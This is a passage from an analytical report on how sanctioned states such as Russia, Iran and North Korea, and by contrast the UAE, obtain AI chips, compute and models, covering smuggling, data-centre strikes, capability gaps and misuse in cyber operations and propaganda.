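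Nvidia stopped supplying Russia almost immediately after the invasion of Ukraine. Sber, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models, had still acquired around 9,000 AI chips by early 2025, according to an insider quoted by RFE/RL (2025), which could not confirm the number. Their total computing power depends heavily on the type of chip. If they were all A100s, they would equal about 2,800 H100s.

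Using customs records, the Finnish broadcaster Yle found that more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products had reached Russia since the invasion, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. The sellers were more than 300 companies in countries such as the UAE, Thailand, Serbia and China, and most of them sold only once. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) gives the total as $108 million. At the black-market prices estimated for China, that would buy 3,000 to 4,000 H100-equivalents.

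Yle's total could overstate or understate the hardware available for training large models. It includes small Nvidia modules, like those Ukrainians have found in the wreckage of drones and missiles, which are no use for such training. But it probably leaves out some large purchases, because customs data record goods only as declared. According to an investigation by the Russian science outlet T-invariant, summarised by UNITED24 Media, Moscow State University has a supercomputer worth at least $37.4 million, built with Nvidia parts that its procurement documents listed under an invented brand name. That would be about a third of Yle's total.

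Russia's trade looks much smaller and more scattered than China's. The average of about $360,000 per company would buy roughly one modern AI server, whereas a single buyer in the Supermicro case received $2.5 billion worth. Russia's economy is about an eighth the size of China's, so scaling down Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China would give Russia some 80,000 H100-equivalents. Public evidence accounts for perhaps a tenth of that. Much of the trade is presumably hidden, as it is in China, but the gap suggests that scaling by economic output overestimates smuggling to smaller states.

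Buying chips seems to have become harder in late 2026:

- Deliveries of AI servers through unofficial imports fell sharply, according to company figures in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026).
- The technology channel Gamers Nexus reported that a supply of H100s and H200s through China was disrupted in November, around the time that Nvidia's chief executive briefly left his job, RBC-Ukraine writes.
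- Nvidia servers in Russia now cost up to a million dollars, according to Antipov (2026), in *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов*. If that buys eight of Nvidia's newest chips, the price is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, well above the Chinese black market. A worldwide shortage explains some of this.
- American controls now also reach Russian customers who rent AI servers abroad, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported.

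Russia cannot make up the shortfall by producing its own chips. It aims to make chips with 65-nanometre features by 2030, which would be about 25 years behind the leading edge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Before the war, Russian companies designed processors and had them made in Taiwan. When the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped deliveries, more than 300,000 finished or half-finished processors were stranded there, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Chinese factories have refused to make the processors instead because they fear American sanctions.

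In October 2026 a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in critical state systems because there were no domestic ones, CNews reported. The following month Sber showed a prototype that computes partly with light and performs more than a trillion operations a second, according to Kommersant. Nvidia's H100 performs about a thousand times as many, though the two figures may not count the same kind of operation.

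### Huawei as an alternative supplier

In May 2026 Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in Beijing that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. He did not say which ones, but Tom's Hardware thinks Huawei's Ascend 950 family was the most likely choice. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of the first version, the 950PR, in 2026. ByteDance had already ordered $5.6 billion worth, and Alibaba and Tencent were also waiting. Huawei could not easily make more, because many of its manufacturer's chips are faulty and each takes about eight months to make.

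Sber had no deal to announce by November. A person familiar with Gref's talks called them inconclusive, according to the Reuters report *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (AsiaOne, 2026).

One per cent of Huawei's planned output would be 7,500 chips, nearly as many as Sber reportedly acquired in three years. The Chinese government could therefore greatly increase Russia's computing power with little harm to its own industry. Some Chinese chips already reach Russia. UNITED24 Media reports that VTB, another large state bank, has been using them since March 2026 for speech recognition, computer vision and generative AI.

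Huawei is a more plausible supplier of chips for running models than for training them. It designed the 950PR chip mainly for inference, and the training version, the 950DT, was not due until the end of 2026. Engineers used to Nvidia hardware would also have to rewrite some of their software. A state that only wanted to run a downloaded or stolen model could accept these drawbacks, but it would depend on Beijing, and most smaller states have less to offer China than Russia does.

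### Data centres and the strikes of October 2026

Russian data centres had about 2.6 gigawatts of grid connections in April 2024, more than OpenAI's computing fleet drew at the end of 2025. But nearly all of that capacity serves ordinary computing, and little is spare. According to The Russia Program, banks told reporters in late 2024 that finding land for a 60-megawatt site in Moscow or St Petersburg could take up to three years. Vladimir Putin said in November 2026 that shortages of electricity, power grids and components were becoming bottlenecks.

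In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres, a Sber data centre and another that served the social network VKontakte, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report. The sites held about 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

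It is unclear how much the strikes damaged Russian AI. Four computing specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) thought soot had probably reached all three Yandex supercomputers, and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. Eleven days later, according to Kommersant, Yandex said that the machines were undamaged and that it had already moved them and would soon have them running again. Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the specialists were inferring the damage from how the buildings were cooled.

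An embargo makes this kind of loss much worse. An American company that lost 4,000 chips could order more, but Yandex would have to go through brokers again. Russia had also increased the risk by requiring companies to store data in the country, though a new decree lets them use data centres abroad if the security services agree.

Kazakhstan is one possible host for Russian developers. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, said in October that it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, the full order would provide about 6,000 H100-equivalents, five times as much as Yandex's three supercomputers. Freedom's founder has cut his business links with Russia, so Russian developers may never use these servers. But the order shows how quickly a much smaller economy can acquire more computing power than Russia's best-known machines provide, if it can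 buy chips openly.

### How far behind Russian models are

Gref, who runs the company that makes GigaChat, said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, Kommersant reported. Since Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, Russia would be roughly a year behind the frontier, though Gref may be understating the gap. Dubow (2025), an outside analyst, was much harsher in January 2025, comparing GigaChat MAX to a version of ChatGPT that was then nearly two years old.

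If both estimates are roughly right, Russia caught up somewhat while its chip supply was poor, most likely because Chinese developers released their models for free. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its models on Alibaba's Qwen and says this cuts costs by up to 90 per cent compared with starting from scratch. The Russia Program writes that some Yandex and Sber models are reportedly adapted from Chinese ones too. To the extent this is true, Gref's six-month estimate partly reflects how long Russian engineers take to adapt a Chinese release.

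The Russia Program goes further and says that Russian companies cannot train large language models from scratch. This seems too strong. DeepSeek's V3, a leading open model of December 2024, used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, 9,000 A100s working together would need

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁴ × 2,800) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁶ seconds,

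or a little under six weeks. If Sber has anything like the chips its insider described, it could train a model of that size, and it says it has trained its largest GigaChat model from scratch. Repeating Grok 4's run on the same chips would take about 16 years.

Russian businesses already use both domestic and foreign models. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54 per cent of the tokens on its platform for business customers, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen processed 21.2 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and an open model from OpenAI 7.5 per cent. Customers on Yandex's platform may favour its models more than other Russian businesses do.

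### Iran

Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, ordered a national AI effort in 2021 and wanted Iran to rank among the world's top ten countries in AI. Sanctions, isolation and a weak economy have severely limited its results, according to *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a study by the American security company Recorded Future.

There is no good public count of Iran's AI chips. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a speed of 0.56 petaflops, about what ten H100s deliver at the same precision. Iran cannot lawfully buy advanced Nvidia chips, so any it has acquired since then presumably came through unofficial resellers. No published investigation seems to have measured this trade as Yle did for Russia. Iranian developers have mostly adapted foreign open models. In 2024, for example, the Iranian company Part AI released Dorna,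 a Persian version of one of Meta's smaller Llama 3 models.

Electricity is a separate problem. In the summers of 2024 and 2025, Iran was short of more than 10 gigawatts at peak times, and the government closed offices and cut power to factories. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 11 megawatts, so a determined government could still power one, but a site on the scale of the largest American ones would be much harder to justify.

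The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Recorded Future expects Iran to prioritize rebuilding its missiles, drones and naval forces, which would leave less money for AI. Iran also imposed severe internet blackouts during the war and the unrest before it. The blackouts probably made it harder for ordinary researchers to download models or use foreign services, a serious handicap for a country with so few chips of its own.

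### North Korea

South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a state research centre, reported in 2025 that North Korean researchers were using older consumer graphics cards. Some press accounts call the card a GeForce RTX 2700, probably a mistake for the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018. Nvidia has never sold an RTX 2700.

An RTX 2070 has 8 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of an H100's. It can run a small open model and is good enough for research on face recognition or speech. Holding one copy of a two-terabyte model would take at least 250 cards, and the links between them are so slow that the model would be barely usable. North Korea may have better cards than those in its published research, since its military would have little reason to describe its equipment.

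Researchers who cannot import hardware could also rent computing power from foreign cloud services. In a study for the website 38 North, described by Data Center Dynamics, nonproliferation researcher Hyuk Kim warned that North Korea could use front companies to do this. Kim found North Korean papers on subjects such as war games that use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. One had a co-author linked to China Unicom, a Chinese state telecoms company. Kim was warning of a possibility and did not accuse any cloud provider of serving North Korea.

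North Koreans use foreign AI services. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies under false identities. Many of them apparently could not write code or communicate professionally in English without it. The commercial chatbot replaced years of training, and the workers needed neither stolen weights nor a domestic data centre to use it.

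Electricity supply would limit a large North Korean AI programme even if chips were easy to buy. South Korean estimates put the country's generation at about 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of just under 3 gigawatts. The computers at New Carlisle alone would use more than a third of that.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has what the other three lack. It has large oil revenues, good relations with Washington and enough electricity to attract foreign data centres. By November 2025 it had also obtained a lot of chips:

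- Microsoft said it had licences to ship chips equal to 81,900 A100s to its data centres there, or about 26,000 H100-equivalents.
- The US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Counting each as a single chip, this is about 88,000 H100-equivalents.

G42 is also building a campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to reach five gigawatts. The first part, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, was due to open in 2026 with 200 megawatts. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would run about 180,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in three months.

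But the UAE does not own all the chips in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft controls its own, and American companies are to run the first part of the campus. The UAE gets rent, jobs, fast access to foreign models and some influence over the companies that depend on its electricity. In an emergency it could perhaps seize the hardware, but it would lose spare parts, software support and all future licences.

In September 2023 the UAE's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open models in the world. The institute had trained it on up to 4,096 A100s, only slightly more than Yandex had in its three supercomputers. Falcon was less capable than GPT-4, which was six months old, but the gap was not enormous.

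Leading developers then increased their spending much faster than the UAE did. In September 2025 G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the same family that T-Bank had used in Moscow. That December the university released K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights that it had trained from scratch, so it was able to build a model without Qwen. The UAE was wealthy and had lawful chips, while T-Bank was under sanctions, but both had apparently decided that a free Chinese model was a sensible place to start.

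Abu Dhabi has tried to gain experience by recruiting abroad. The university hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University, and has opened laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris to employ people who don't want to move to the Gulf. This is a sensible way to acquire tacit knowledge, and much more direct than stealing documents. But recruits can leave. Three researchers who had worked on Falcon founded Adaptive ML in Paris in 2023.

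The UAE still seems to lack a large team that has built several frontier models in a row, and enough customers to pay for the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic can raise tens of billions of dollars partly because investors expect huge sales. The UAE would have to pay for most of a similar programme with public money, and it may reasonably prefer to invest in the American companies and rent them data centre space.

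A small country with most of its compute in one place is also an easy target, however it obtained the chips. According to Fortune, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain during the war with Iran, and in September 2026 Amazon said it could not restore access to the data and other resources at two of the three.

### Do the embargoes explain the gap?

Gref blames a shortage of computing capacity. He told a conference in September 2026 that the winners are those who can run many experiments at once, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. This fits Denain and Wu's finding that developers spend most of their research compute on experiments. Gref has an interest in blaming hardware rather than Sber's management, but the falling rank of Russia's supercomputers supports his explanation. Chervonenkis had dropped from 19th to 79th in the world by June 2025,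 and no other Russian system had overtaken it.

People with a Yandex background could evidently build large AI clusters once they were free to buy the chips. Nebius is the nearest thing to a test of this. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up the Dutch company, and its first supercomputer was in a former Yandex data centre in Finland. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that by June 2025 Nebius had one in Iceland with a peak speed of 338 petaflops, more than ten times that of Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer. Nebius later signed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power.

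This comparison is imperfect because leaving Russia gave Nebius more than chips. The economist Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that no company based in Russia could have won the Microsoft contract, even without sanctions, because no global corporation would let Russian state agencies see its data. Kiselev blames weak property rights and courts that cannot protect a successful business from the elite. Russian research spending has barely grown as a share of the economy since 2010, years before the chip controls. In Iran, a boom in technology companies during the 2010s ended when members of the elite took them over.

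Skilled staff were also scarce in Russia. The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race* reported that Yandex and Sber struggled to find people with the right experience, most of whom already worked for American companies. The war made this worse by driving specialists abroad, so the shortage is partly connected to the sanctions.

Most countries that can buy chips freely are not at the frontier either. In *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (2026), a researcher at Russia's Gaidar Institute says Russia is level with Singapore and Japan in the number of AI cloud clusters that its own companies run. The count doesn't reflect the size of the clusters, and Japan's are surely larger. But Japan still has no frontier developer, despite having money, engineers and legal access to chips.

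Comparing Russia with the UAE gives a rough estimate of how much the embargo contributes to Russia's gap with OpenAI. The known Russian chips, owned by Yandex and Sber, total between 4,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. The UAE had licences for about 110,000, and OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. If Russia without an embargo had done as well as the UAE, its stock would have been 11 to 28 times larger, but OpenAI's would still have been about 15 times larger than that. On this estimate, the embargo accounts for about half of the gap, measured in multiples, and other factors account for the rest.

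The estimate depends heavily on the UAE being a fair stand-in for Russia. Russia's economy is about four times as large as the UAE's and it has many more engineers, so it might have bought more, but it is also fighting an expensive war. The Russian bank Sber earned about $17 billion in 2024, less than half the initial capital needed for a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

The embargo matters less for North Korea, and probably for Iran, because they would run short of money, electricity or experienced staff long before they matched Russia's computing power. It still limits what they can do at a smaller scale, because a few thousand modern chips would fit within either country's power supply and be enough to run many copies of a strong model.

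### Cyber operations, drones and surveillance

The three embargoed states can do a lot of harm without frontier models of their own. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, far more than it would cost to run a stolen model for a year. The country already had skilled people and a government willing to use them.

Iran's experience in 2026 suggests that existing AI mostly makes such states faster at what they already do. Recorded Future found that Iranian hackers had used AI for research, coding and translation, but that their basic methods had not changed. Some used American products, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The security firm HarfangLab found that AI had helped the attackers in one campaign against human rights activists work quickly, but could not make up for their lack of technical understanding.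 A stronger model might have made up for it, which is a reason to worry about theft even if the thief never trains a model.

AI helped Iran most with propaganda. A group whose customers include the Iranian government could make a two-minute animated video in about 24 hours. Posts from Iranian diplomatic accounts, many of them made with AI, drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, though views are not evidence that anyone changed their mind. The campaign reached this audience with tools that millions of people use.

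Drones and surveillance need even less computing power. A drone that recognises a target runs a small model on a small chip. Export controls designed to stop shipments of thousands of data centre processors do little to stop sales of single modules that are also used in ordinary robots and cameras. North Korea said in March 2025 that it had tested attack drones equipped with AI. Iran uses Russian and Chinese surveillance technology, which Recorded Future thinks probably helped it suppress the protests of January 2026. These systems rely on face recognition, which was good enough for police work years before modern chatbots existed.
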